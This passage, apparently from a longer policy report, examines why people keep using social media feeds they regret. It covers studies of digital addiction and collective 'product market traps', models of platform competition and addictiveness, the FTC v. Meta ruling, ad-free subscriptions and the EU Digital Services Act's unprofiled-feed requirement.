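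An extension changes what participants see, but not what everybody else posts. If a platform calmed every feed, people who became less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds too. Creators would also adapt. Politicians have little reason to rewrite their posts for a few thousand volunteers, but many would if the change affected every user. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that their systems would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them than they did in the study.

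That is plausible for network effects, but creators' responses could help or hurt. Facebook also intended its 2018 change to improve relations between people, yet divisive posts benefited from it. A system that rewards compassion can only reward text that its AI model classifies as compassionate, and creators would learn to write such text. For example, a post might use a moving personal story to attack the other party. Creators would learn more about what the system rewards the longer it ran across a whole platform, and no experiment on a few thousand people can reproduce that learning.

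Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system for running customised feeds on Bluesky and related apps. It will let people use prosocial feeds outside an experiment, and if enough people do, creators will have a reason to notice. But the people who choose such a feed will already have wanted one, so comparing them with other users won't show how the feed affected them.

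## Why people keep using feeds they wish did not exist

More than 5 billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. They choose to use it, but that doesn't necessarily mean they benefit. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), cites a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several widely used platforms had never been invented.

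People might keep using such an app because it has become a habit they find hard to break, in which case they would gain from using it less, whatever other people did. They might also stay because everyone they know is there. Leaving alone would then make them worse off, so they would gain only if other people left too.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment to measure how much of people's social media use comes from poor self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. At the start, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and 42% wanted no change.

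Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means that a person uses something more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues designed a separate test for each.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

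To test self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the tool for three weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do because the tool only restricts their own use.

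Participants also predicted their own future use almost correctly. The control group underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, and people who received the bonus correctly expected to keep using the apps less after it ended. But this foresight did little to change their behaviour. They knew about the bonus three weeks ahead, which gave them a reason to start weakening the habit early, but they hardly did so.

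Return visits may not show that a feed is worth having. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users who foresee a bad session don't open the app. But participants in Allcott and colleagues' study foresaw their overuse fairly accurately and opened the apps anyway. Perhaps they thought the apps were worth having despite the overuse. However, opening an app can be as impulsive as staying on it, and over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones immediately on waking.

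Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits alone reduced use by 22 minutes a day. The other 26 come from the model, in which less use today weakens the habit and so reduces use later. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on assumptions, such as how quickly a habit fades. But they also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. If the limits removed only some of them, the true figure would be higher.

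Individuals also differ widely from this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a policy brief with the same title that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

They stress that overuse doesn't prove that social media harms people overall. Someone can drink more coffee than they would like and still be glad that coffee exists. The researchers put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The bonus raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as much as four weeks without Facebook did in the experiment mentioned in the previous section. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and happiness, anxiety and depression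 did not change significantly.

It is unclear how well the estimate applies to TikTok today. The participants were volunteers, aged 34 on average, who took part in the first months of the pandemic, and short videos have become far more popular since. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect.

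### The cost of being the only one absent

A student with excellent self-control might still spend an hour a day on TikTok because their friends talk about it at lunch. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether such social pressure could keep people on platforms that make them worse off (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a value on four weeks of TikTok or Instagram under different conditions.

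| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers pay others taking part to leave too | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university leaves, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

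The figures are averages, and students disagreed widely. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred the campus-wide switch-off to carrying on as normal. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to have it switched off for those who did, compared with $43 across users and non-users together.

Answers to hypothetical questions can be unreliable, so the researchers attached money to the students' answers. For the question about leaving the app by themselves, they told students that a computer would generate an offer and that one student at each university would be selected at random. If the offer was higher than the selected student's minimum price, the student would receive the full offer for leaving the app. If it was lower, nothing would happen.

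This gives students a reason to be honest. Suppose the least a student would accept is $50. If they claim to need $80 and the computer offers $70, they miss a deal they wanted. If they claim to need only $30 and the computer offers $40, they have to give up TikTok for less than it is worth to them. The researchers would check profiles and phone usage records before paying anyone.

For the campus-wide question, one student's choice would apply to everyone taking part. Each student first chose between a switch-off and no change, with no money on either side. Those who preferred the switch-off then chose between it and no change plus, say, $40 for themselves. The other students would receive just enough to compensate them, so the deciding student didn't have to worry about leaving them worse off. If the deciding student went back to the app early, the switch-off would end for everybody.

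### Why the sign flips

The same student can demand $55 to leave TikTok and also pay $24 to get rid of it, because the two questions compare using TikTok with different things. The first compares it with being absent while everyone else stays. The second compares it with nobody on campus having it. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the two averages together imply these values for a TikTok user:

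| Situation | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including this student | −$24 |
| Everybody else uses it | −$79 |

Compared with TikTok not existing, the average student is $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. Students therefore keep using it, and the average student would have to be paid $55 to stop. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each person makes a sensible choice but many end up using something they wish didn't exist.

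Economists usually measure the benefit of a free app by asking what people would need to be paid to give it up. The $55 is this amount, called consumer surplus. It correctly measures what one person would lose by leaving while everyone else stays, but it equals the benefit of the app's existence only if the app doesn't affect people who don't use it. That is roughly true of most products. A neighbour's washing machine, for example, doesn't make anyone else's life worse. When being off an app is painful, consumer surplus includes relief from that pain as a benefit, even though the app caused it.

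The researchers put the same questions to 272 student users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, to check that students weren't just hostile to technology companies. These students placed a positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them. Their valuations fell when the question changed from one person to everyone, so a general dislike of technology or of other people's phone use may explain part of the result for Instagram. But the fall was significantly larger for Instagram.

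### Fear of missing out

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. They sorted the answers by reason, and an answer could fall under more than one.

| Reason for staying | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 40% | 76% |
| Addiction | 33% | 11% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 21% |

Fear of missing out is by far the most common reason people keep using Instagram, where they follow their friends. On TikTok it is only slightly more common than addiction. When these TikTok users were asked how they would feel if they alone left, about 35% mentioned missing out, but 33% said they wouldn't much mind, and 17% expected to benefit. For many of them, habit may be a bigger obstacle to leaving than fear of missing out.

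The $39 figure is another reason not to attribute all TikTok use to fear of missing out. If that fear were the only reason, the app should have lost most of its value once classmates were leaving too, but it kept about 70%. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few on campus who still have access, or may use the app for things unrelated to their classmates.

### The status race

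Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton have built a mathematical model of how a harmful network, which they call a "bad network", can grow. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*, the network begins with "instigators", who join early because they gain visibility and status. Once they have joined, others lose more by staying away, until even "resistors" who dislike the platform sign up.

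In a simplified example with invented numbers, five friends consider joining an app, and anyone who stays off loses 1 point for each friend already on it.

| Friend | What using the app does for them | Cost of staying off when they decide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Joins |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | Joins |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2 | Joins |
| 4 | −2.5 | 3 | Joins |
| 5 | −3.5 | 4 | Joins |

All five friends end up on the app, and together they are 7 points worse off than they would be without it. Now suppose that each friend who stays off loses only 0.4 points for each member on the app. Friend 2 would lose 0.4 points by staying off and 0.5 by joining, so Friend 2 stays off, and so do the others. The app has one member, and the group loses only 0.6 points in total.

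In the model, the strength of this pressure depends on how much a platform makes people care about how they compare with others. Slack and Dropbox encourage little comparison, but visible likes, views and follower counts encourage a lot. They start what the researchers call a rat race, in which people promote themselves ever harder for status that they can't all have. Intensifying the race tends to enlarge the network while harming its members, so a platform that profits from size has a reason to intensify it. Instagram tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021, partly "to make it less of a competition", but then made hiding them optional. As with other feed controls, most people probably keep the default, which is to show them.

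The model proves that a harmful network could grow without addiction. It can't show that the problem has less to do with addiction or willpower than most people assume, although UNSW BusinessThink presents the research that way. A third of the TikTok users who wished the app did not exist told Bursztyn and colleagues that addiction kept them there. The rat race is also a better explanation for people who post than for people who only watch, since someone who uses TikTok to follow strangers' cooking videos isn't competing with anyone.

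### How far to trust the trap

The switch-off never took place, because the researchers had promised to carry it out only where they recruited two thirds of the students, and they did not reach that share at any university. Students in the Instagram and navigation experiments put the chance of reaching it at about 45%, so many of them took the possibility seriously, and those who thought it more likely did not give Instagram's existence a higher value. Still, the students were valuing something they had never experienced, and they might have found a month without TikTok duller or more pleasant than they expected.

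The students who took part were also probably more likely than average to want the apps gone. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join the part with real stakes. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The average for the two groups, weighted by size, is about 47%, which is lower but still a large share of users.

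Only 33% of TikTok users in the main sample preferred a world without the app, although 60% chose the four-week switch-off. A month's break shared by everyone on campus is a much smaller change than losing TikTok for good, and may appeal to people who like the app but feel they use it too much. The 33% is therefore a better guide to how many students wish TikTok didn't exist, though no money depended on that answer.

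The survey allowed different ranges of values for the two choices, but this matters little. Students could give values as low as −$210 for the campus-wide switch-off, but not below zero for leaving alone, since anyone can delete an app for free. When the researchers recalculated the average for leaving alone as if everyone who had asked for no payment had wanted to pay $210 to leave, it fell from $55 to $38 for TikTok, still far above zero.

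Other experiments find that people value access highly. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, studied 19,923 American users and estimated that they valued a month's access at $78 for X, $87 for LinkedIn, $91 for Instagram and $101 for Facebook. These high values are compatible with a trap, because the researchers asked what people would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. The students answered $55 to the same question.

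Aral and colleagues also estimated that only 8% to 24% of the value came from people's direct connections. Most of it must come from other sources, such as posts by strangers or the size of the network. This makes it less likely that people stay mainly to avoid losing touch with particular friends, though they could still fear missing what everyone is talking about.

There is good evidence that a substantial minority of American students are in such a trap. The evidence on whether TikTok makes the average student worse off is weaker, and we can conclude little from it about older adults, who may feel less pressure to keep up, or about children, who may feel more.

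### What a better feed could cure

Platforms could do a lot to reduce overuse. Allcott and colleagues call a feature engaging if people planning their week would allow themselves more of it, and addictive if they would restrict it. A platform could apply the same test to types of video and show fewer of those that people want to limit. Habit would then help people cut back, because watching less now makes it easier to watch less later.

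Better time limits would help too, since no ranking formula can stop somebody reaching for their phone as soon as they wake up. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could override a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. A short wait may be enough for the temptation to pass while still letting people through when they have a good reason, but most phones' built-in tools allow an immediate override.

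A better feed can do little to reduce the harm of being left out. Suppose TikTok improved its videos so much that using it was worth $30 more to each student over four weeks. The average user would go from −$24 to +$6 and be glad that TikTok existed. But being the only student without it would still be worth −$79, or even lower if the improvement attracted more classmates, so a student who wanted nothing to do with TikTok would be under at least as much pressure to join as before.

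The surveys that platforms use to train their feeds would not detect the problem either. A student may truthfully say that a video was worth their time because everyone at lunch was quoting it. People answering questions about a video take everyone else's viewing as given, as do people answering the $55 question. To find a trap, a platform would have to ask users whether they would prefer that nobody had the app, and it has little commercial reason to do so.

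Some of what people lose by staying off a platform results from product decisions outside the ranking formula. Bursztyn and colleagues note in their brief that people without accounts cannot see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Notifications can also draw attention to whatever a person would most regret missing. Companies could reverse these choices, but making life without the product worse can raise demand, just as improving the product can.

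Reducing overuse might indirectly relieve some of the social pressure. If one person's overuse draws in their friends, as Allcott and colleagues suggest in their brief, then people would miss less by staying off a feed that helped everyone watch less. They have not estimated the size of this effect.

Otherwise, people have to leave together. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed. Some of the researchers who ran the student experiment have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media. But the experiment's results suggest that such agreements may not last, because students still valued TikTok at $39 when their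 classmates were leaving it, so each would have a reason to go back.

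## Whether competition rewards feeds that users judge beneficial

Giving up social media is hard when everyone else stays on it, but someone unhappy with TikTok can more easily switch to Instagram or YouTube. If enough people switched for that reason, platforms would have a commercial motive to build feeds that people are glad to have used.

### The case for optimism

A feed can hold someone for an evening with videos they don't value, but people who keep regretting the time they spend will open the app less often, and some will delete it. A platform that learns what its users want, whether from surveys, controls or closer analysis of their behaviour, will keep them for longer. After a few years it will have more users than its rivals and sell more advertising, so the rivals will have to copy it or shrink, even if nobody in the industry is public-spirited.

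Some of the platforms' own experiments fit this account. Sending extra notifications reduced engagement on Facebook over a year, demoting trashy videos eventually raised YouTube's watch time, and ranking Reels by survey answers raised Meta's retention. In all three cases the company did better by treating users better, though the benefit took time to appear in the Facebook and YouTube experiments.

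Short-video feeds also look easy to switch between. Someone who left Facebook in 2012 lost their friends' posts, but a TikTok user may follow nobody and so have none to lose. In the Northeastern audit, TikTok's feed adapted to new accounts within a couple of hundred videos, and a rival with similar technology could learn a new user's tastes about as fast. People can also keep several apps and move ten minutes a day from one to another, so a company could start losing money on a bad feed long before users delete their accounts.

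### More rivals, safer products

Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022) apply this argument to antitrust law in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*. They argue that social media is addictive, that heavy use harms mental health, and that too few companies compete for users. They expect that if there were more rivals, some would compete on safety. A less addictive platform would have a reason to explain its merits, advertise to parents and develop measures of quality. People might consult independent ratings of feeds, as they do for washing machines. On this view, antitrust enforcers should be especially wary of mergers that remove a company that might have offered a safer platform.

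A social media monopoly could leave users worse off even as they use the product more. A cigarette monopolist would raise prices, so people would smoke less and public health might improve. A social media monopolist, by contrast, charges users nothing and earns more the longer they stay. Rosenquist and colleagues therefore expect it to use its power to make the product more addictive and fill it with more advertisements.

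This matters in court because American judges often use output, the quantity people consume, as a proxy for how much they benefit. That is reasonable for most products. If people buy more bread and nothing else has changed, bread has probably become cheaper or better. But nobody would count the extra pills an addicted patient takes as a benefit. When companies defend a merger by pointing to extra minutes of use, Rosenquist and colleagues want them to show that those minutes do people good. Short visits from many new users would be fairly good evidence of that, but teenagers staying on later at night would not.

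A safer platform might fail. If its users spend less time on it, it sells fewer advertisements. If it charges a subscription instead, it seems to be charging for something that its rivals give away. And because people can't easily see how a feed affects them, companies compete on the quality that users perceive, which may differ from the quality they get.

### When attention is scarce

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competition between platforms that can sacrifice service quality to hold more attention. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides their time among the ones they joined. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once the user has joined, the next minute there is more tempting. Platforms earn money in proportion to the time users spend on them. As in Kleinberg and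 colleagues' model, a far-sighted self decides whether to join and an impulsive one decides how long to stay.

Competition limits how addictive a platform can be, because a user with a second app loses less by not joining the first, so each platform has to remain worth joining. But competition also rewards addictiveness, because each platform can take time from the other by being harder to put down.

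The balance depends on how much more time the user could give. Ichihashi and Kim draw their graphs with this formula:

user's benefit from a platform = 1 − e^−(time spent − addictiveness)

Addictiveness works like a toll, since the user has to spend that much time on the platform before getting any benefit from it. Each unit of time also costs the user 0.5, the value of whatever else they could have done. If we call the units hours, the formula gives these results:

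| Hours the user can spare | Number of platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If only one platform existed, a user with half an hour to spare would spend all of it there even if the platform were harmless, so it would gain nothing by becoming addictive. When a second platform enters, the two compete for shares of that half hour by becoming more addictive. Each ends up with 15 minutes, and the user is worse off despite having a choice of services.

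A user with an hour to spare would leave a harmless platform after about 42 minutes. A platform with no rival therefore has a reason to become addictive, because it can then keep the user for the full hour, leaving the user with no net benefit. A rival helps here because the user could leave a platform that addictive.

If making a service addictive costs enough money, the platforms can end up worse off too. Each invests in holding attention because the others do, and all of them would earn more if they agreed to limit this spending. Users who restrict their own time don't solve the problem, because one person's restriction is too small to change how a platform designs its service for everyone.

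Ichihashi and Kim's results suggest that the optimists would be right under either of two conditions. The first is that each person can use only one platform. Competition would then drive addictiveness to zero, because everybody would pick the least addictive platform. This condition fails because people can keep many apps on their phones. The second is that whatever makes a feed more attractive to join also makes people want to stay longer. Competition then improves quality, however scarce attention is. Matching videos more closely to people's tastes probably meets this condition, but cliffhangers and autoplay may not.

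In this model, users foresee how each app will affect them and avoid apps that aren't worth using. Participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues foresaw their overuse but still opened the apps.

### Users who account for harm and users who don't

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models competition between an established platform with some advantage, such as better data, and a challenger. Each decides how much harmful content to show, meaning content that keeps people on for longer but leaves them worse off. Aware users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and unaware users don't. Someone who knows about the harm but believes it only happens to other people behaves like an unaware user. Banchio and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey that found this belief to be common among American teenagers.

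An invented example shows why the share of aware users matters. Suppose an established platform can choose between two feeds. A harmful feed gets 1.5 hours a day from each unaware user but loses all the aware ones, while a mild feed keeps everyone for 1 hour a day. The harmful feed earns more if 1.5 times the unaware share is greater than 1, which means fewer than a third of users are aware.

If a rival enters the market, the established platform has to make its feed even milder to keep the aware users, and people then stay for only 0.8 hours. The harmful feed then earns more than the milder one if fewer than 47% of users are aware.

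| Aware users | Hours from a harmful feed | Hours from a mild feed, no rival | Hours from a milder feed, with a rival | Best choice without a rival | Best choice with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 100 | 80 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 40 | 90 | 100 | 80 | Mild | Harmful |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 80 | Mild | Milder |

When few users are aware, the established platform shows as much harmful content as it can, with or without a rival. Aware users go to the challenger but gain little, because they have no decent alternative and the challenger can add harmful content until its feed is barely worth using. If the challenger improves its technology, it can add more harmful content without losing them.

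When most users are aware of harm, competition helps everyone, including those who never think about it. The established platform has to offer a feed at least as good as that of a challenger that shows no harmful content. In the full model, it then keeps every user, provided its advantage is large enough. The market would therefore look like a monopoly at its healthiest, because the threat of losing users is enough to keep the feed good.

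In the middle case, competition may fail to reward beneficial feeds. A rival makes aware users harder to keep, so the established platform may stop trying to keep them and exploit the rest.

Neither platform settles on a fixed policy in that case. If the established platform always showed the maximum amount of harmful content, the challenger could show more of it too. The established platform could then win back the aware users with a feed only slightly better than the challenger's. Each would keep improving its feed in response to the other until the established platform found it more profitable to go back to showing the maximum. Banchio and colleagues prove that competition leaves users worse off when the aware share is just above the lower threshold, and better off when it is above the upper one. Between those points, users could end up better or worse off.

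The effect of competition also depends on how strong the rival is. In the row with 40 aware users, a weak rival might force the mild feed down only from 1 hour per user to 0.95. The mild feed would still get more viewing than the harmful one, 95 hours against 90, so the platform would keep it and users would get a slightly better feed. A stronger rival that forced it down to 0.8 would leave the mild feed with only 80 hours, and the platform would switch to the harmful one. Banchio and colleagues find the same pattern in a numerical version of their model. As the challenger improves, users benefit up to a point, and then harmful content jumps on both platforms.

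The 33% and 47% are only illustrations. In one of Banchio and colleagues' own numerical examples, the thresholds are 8% and 14%, so a small minority of aware users would be enough to discipline the market. Nobody has measured the thresholds for TikTok. The researchers say they are designing a study to measure awareness and exposure to harmful content on real platforms.

Awareness of the harm may also not be enough. In another version of the model, everyone understands the harm, but habit or fear of missing out ties some people to the established platform, and the results are similar. TikTok may be in no danger of losing a student caught in the collective trap, even if the student knows exactly what it does to them.

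Both models assume that platforms gain attention by making users worse off, so they can't show how often that happens. When a feed improves by dropping videos that bore or disgust people, users and the company both gain, and neither model gives a reason to expect competition to prevent such improvements.

### How Meta responded to TikTok

TikTok's arrival in the United States in 2018 is the best real-world test of whether rivals follow a successful feed. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, accused Meta of holding an illegal monopoly. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram's only competitors in connecting friends and family were Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, and that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect its position. In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of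 Columbia ruled against the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), finding that TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta's apps and that Meta therefore has no monopoly today.

TikTok quickly hurt Meta. Young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. By 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it. Meta responded by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. TikTok later told Australian regulators that the three were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". TikTok also added ways to find and message friends.

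Between early 2023 and early 2025, Reels' share of the time Americans spent on Facebook more than doubled, and its share of their time on Instagram more than tripled. They now spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends.

Rivals do follow a successful feed. Meta rebuilt two of the world's largest apps within a few years because a competitor was taking its users' time. Users also benefited, because Reels carries fewer advertisements than the rest of Meta's apps. This cost Meta revenue in the short term, and the FTC itself attributed the lighter load to competition in short videos. But the companies all converged on the same kind of feed, so someone who finds TikTok too hard to put down would find two of its rivals very similar.

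John List, an economist who testified for Meta, ran an experiment on where people spend their time when they use Facebook or Instagram less. He tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut that use by about two thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. A ratio of 1 would mean that the app gained time in proportion to how much people already used it.

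| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Apart from the phone's web browser, no other app had a ratio much above 1. The court took this as proof that the apps compete. It also suggests that they compete for the same hours of users' time, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model, that kind of competition makes feeds more addictive. But people in the experiment left because they were paid to, and people who leave because short videos disgust them might go elsewhere.

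An appeals court may reverse the ruling. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the FTC was asking the court to reinstate the case. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reported in August that Meta's reply relies on how few friends' posts remain in its feeds. The appeal concerns whether Meta has a monopoly, so a reversal wouldn't change the evidence about what happened to the feeds.

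### What the court inferred from time spent

The FTC also argued that Meta had neglected what its users valued most. In surveys, users kept saying they wanted more posts from friends. The court answered that friends were posting less, so Meta was running out of friends' posts to show. Meta's internal documents contain good evidence for this. The court added that users' actions "tell a different story" from their survey answers.

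Its evidence on actions is weaker than that phrase suggests. Facebook had shown some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and time on the app hardly changed in either group. This shows that friends' posts don't bring in extra minutes, but not that people were indifferent to them, because a feed can become better or worse without changing how long people use it. If the surveys were right, Facebook could have given people more of what they asked for with almost no loss of time spent on the app, but competition for their time gave it no reason to do so.

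The court relied more heavily on a test of Reels itself. Meta withheld Reels from a control group of Instagram users and gave it to the rest. Those with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The court concluded from this that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

The extra time is the kind of evidence Rosenquist and colleagues tell courts to distrust. The drop in quitting is better evidence, though some users may have stayed out of habit or fear of missing out.

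Meta's satisfaction surveys bear on the first step of the optimists' argument. For years Meta has asked people how satisfied they are with its apps and whether they think the apps care about their users, and the scores have fallen. The FTC took this as a sign that people were unhappy but had nowhere else to go. Meta's head of research testified that the scores mostly follow news coverage, and the court agreed, partly because the scores differ widely between countries where the apps are identical. One internal study found that the scores had no consistent effect on how much people posted, commented or liked, or on advertising revenue. That is unsurprising if the scores just measure Meta's reputation. But if they partly measure what people think of the product, people can become less happy with a feed without Meta detecting any loss of activity or revenue.

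The court was deciding a narrower question than whether these feeds benefit people. It accepted that Meta's apps might still be worse than they would be with more competition, but said this is hard to prove directly.

### Paying with money instead of attention

A platform that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to keep people watching for another hour. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that earn only a fixed fee set addictiveness to zero, because extra time earns them no more money.

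Users aren't always better off with paid platforms, because they have to pay the fees. Suppose there are two platforms and the user has one hour that they can't use for anything else. With the same formula as before, free platforms leave the user with a benefit of 0.56, and paid ones leave 0.48 after fees. This is because a user who quits one addictive platform gets a lot out of spending the freed half hour on the other, so each has to offer more to keep the user.

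Few people have chosen to pay for feeds without advertisements. European regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram, which cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. According to testimony at the 2025 trial, fewer than one user in 10,000 had subscribed. Advertisements also don't seem to bother people much. When Facebook removed them for a small group of users, those users spent only 7% more time on the app.

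The small number of subscribers to Meta's ad-free service is discouraging for anyone who hopes that subscriptions will replace advertising, but it is weaker evidence about demand for a better feed, because Meta was selling the removal of advertisements. Nobody has offered TikTok or Instagram users a paid feed that aims to leave them glad of the time they spent on it, and a company with so few subscribers would have little reason to build one.

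People do pay for video elsewhere, such as the $17.99 a month that Netflix charges in the United States for its version without advertisements, but Netflix offers films and series that they can't watch for free. Subscription services still want engagement, since subscribers who stop watching tend to cancel, though Netflix has less reason than TikTok to keep someone watching for a third hour in the same evening.

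### Networks that offer more choice

X, Threads and Bluesky compete for people who want to read short posts. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2026), a conference presentation by Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, uses them as an example. According to the presentation, X moved towards harmful but engaging content after Elon Musk bought it, and the users who minded most left for Threads and Bluesky. This left X with users who were less sensitive to the harm, so it had less reason to limit such content.

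If that is right, leaving can have the opposite effect to the one the optimists expect, because the people most likely to leave are those whose complaints would have pushed the platform to improve. Banchio and colleagues haven't tested this account, and people also left X because of its owner's politics, which has little to do with how a feed ranks posts.

Bluesky removes one obstacle to competition by letting outsiders supply feeds, so people can change their feed and keep their friends and followers. The election experiment on Bluesky suggests that a better feed could win under those conditions, since people's enjoyment of the network fell with the engagement-ranked feed but not with the constructive one. But Bluesky is small, and Bonsai and GreenEarth, the feed-building projects described earlier, came from researchers. They show that people can build such feeds, but not whether anyone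 can make a living from them.

The large platforms have also begun to compete on how much choice they give users. TikTok, Instagram, Threads and Facebook now all offer topic controls. This looks like the copying that the optimists predict, although regulators were also pressing for more user control. So far the companies have copied only the ability to choose topics.

### What would have to be true

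Competition will reward feeds that users judge beneficial only if regretting time spent on a feed changes what users do, and soon enough for companies to notice. A platform that chooses a feed after a two-week test will miss users who gradually leave over a year. To detect this, a platform could spend a year showing randomly chosen users a feed that scores highly on next-day satisfaction, and measure whether they stay longer than other users.

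People also have to be able to tell which feed is better for them. Participants in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study often failed to recognise the feed that followed the value sliders they had just set. Working out which of two apps leaves you better rested or better informed after six months is much harder. The independent ratings that Rosenquist and colleagues imagine might help, but raters would need data on how users fare, and the platforms hold most of it.

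Competition rewards feeds that users judge beneficial only if three conditions hold. Users must be able to switch to a different kind of feed without losing their friends or their place in the conversation. Enough users must care about the difference that their leaving would hurt the platform. The better feed must also attract at least as much valuable attention as it gives up.

These conditions hold fairly well for irrelevant or offensive videos. People notice them at once and swipe away, and a rival that shows fewer of them is plainly nicer to use. Survey-trained ranking has also had its clearest results with such videos. But the conditions hold poorly for the last hour of a long evening's scrolling. A platform that helped people stop an hour earlier would lose the advertising revenue from that hour, and List's experiment suggests that some of its users would spend the hour on YouTube or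 TikTok instead of going to bed.

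## What regulators and courts are asking platforms to change

Competition gives platforms little reason to help people stop scrolling, but fines and damages can make it more expensive to keep them scrolling. A legal rule can also bind every company at once, so no company loses users to a rival by improving its feed first.

How well a fine works depends on its size, likelihood and frequency. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue makes an extra $600 million in profit each year from a feed that maximises watch time. European law allows a fine of up to 6% of revenue, or $1.8 billion in this case. If the company puts the chance of the full fine at 20%, the expected cost is $360 million, less than one year's extra profit. At 50%, it is $900 million, still less than two years' extra profit. A single fine after a long investigation may therefore change little unless regulators also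 make the company alter the feed.

A common rule can benefit the companies too. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms can all earn more if they agree to limit what they spend on holding attention. Meta seems to have seen some advantage in this. Huamani (2026) reported in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* that Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar standards after settling with American states in August 2026.

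### The European duty to offer an unprofiled feed

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. TikTok users in Europe who choose this option get videos that are popular locally and worldwide.

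The option of a feed without personalisation reduced problematic use in Masciantonio and Gugushvili's experiment, but people have to find it and select it. It also removes all personalisation, including any based on which videos a user would call worth their time, because predicting that is profiling too. Article 38 therefore lets people refuse a personalised feed but gives them no right to a personalised feed with a different goal.

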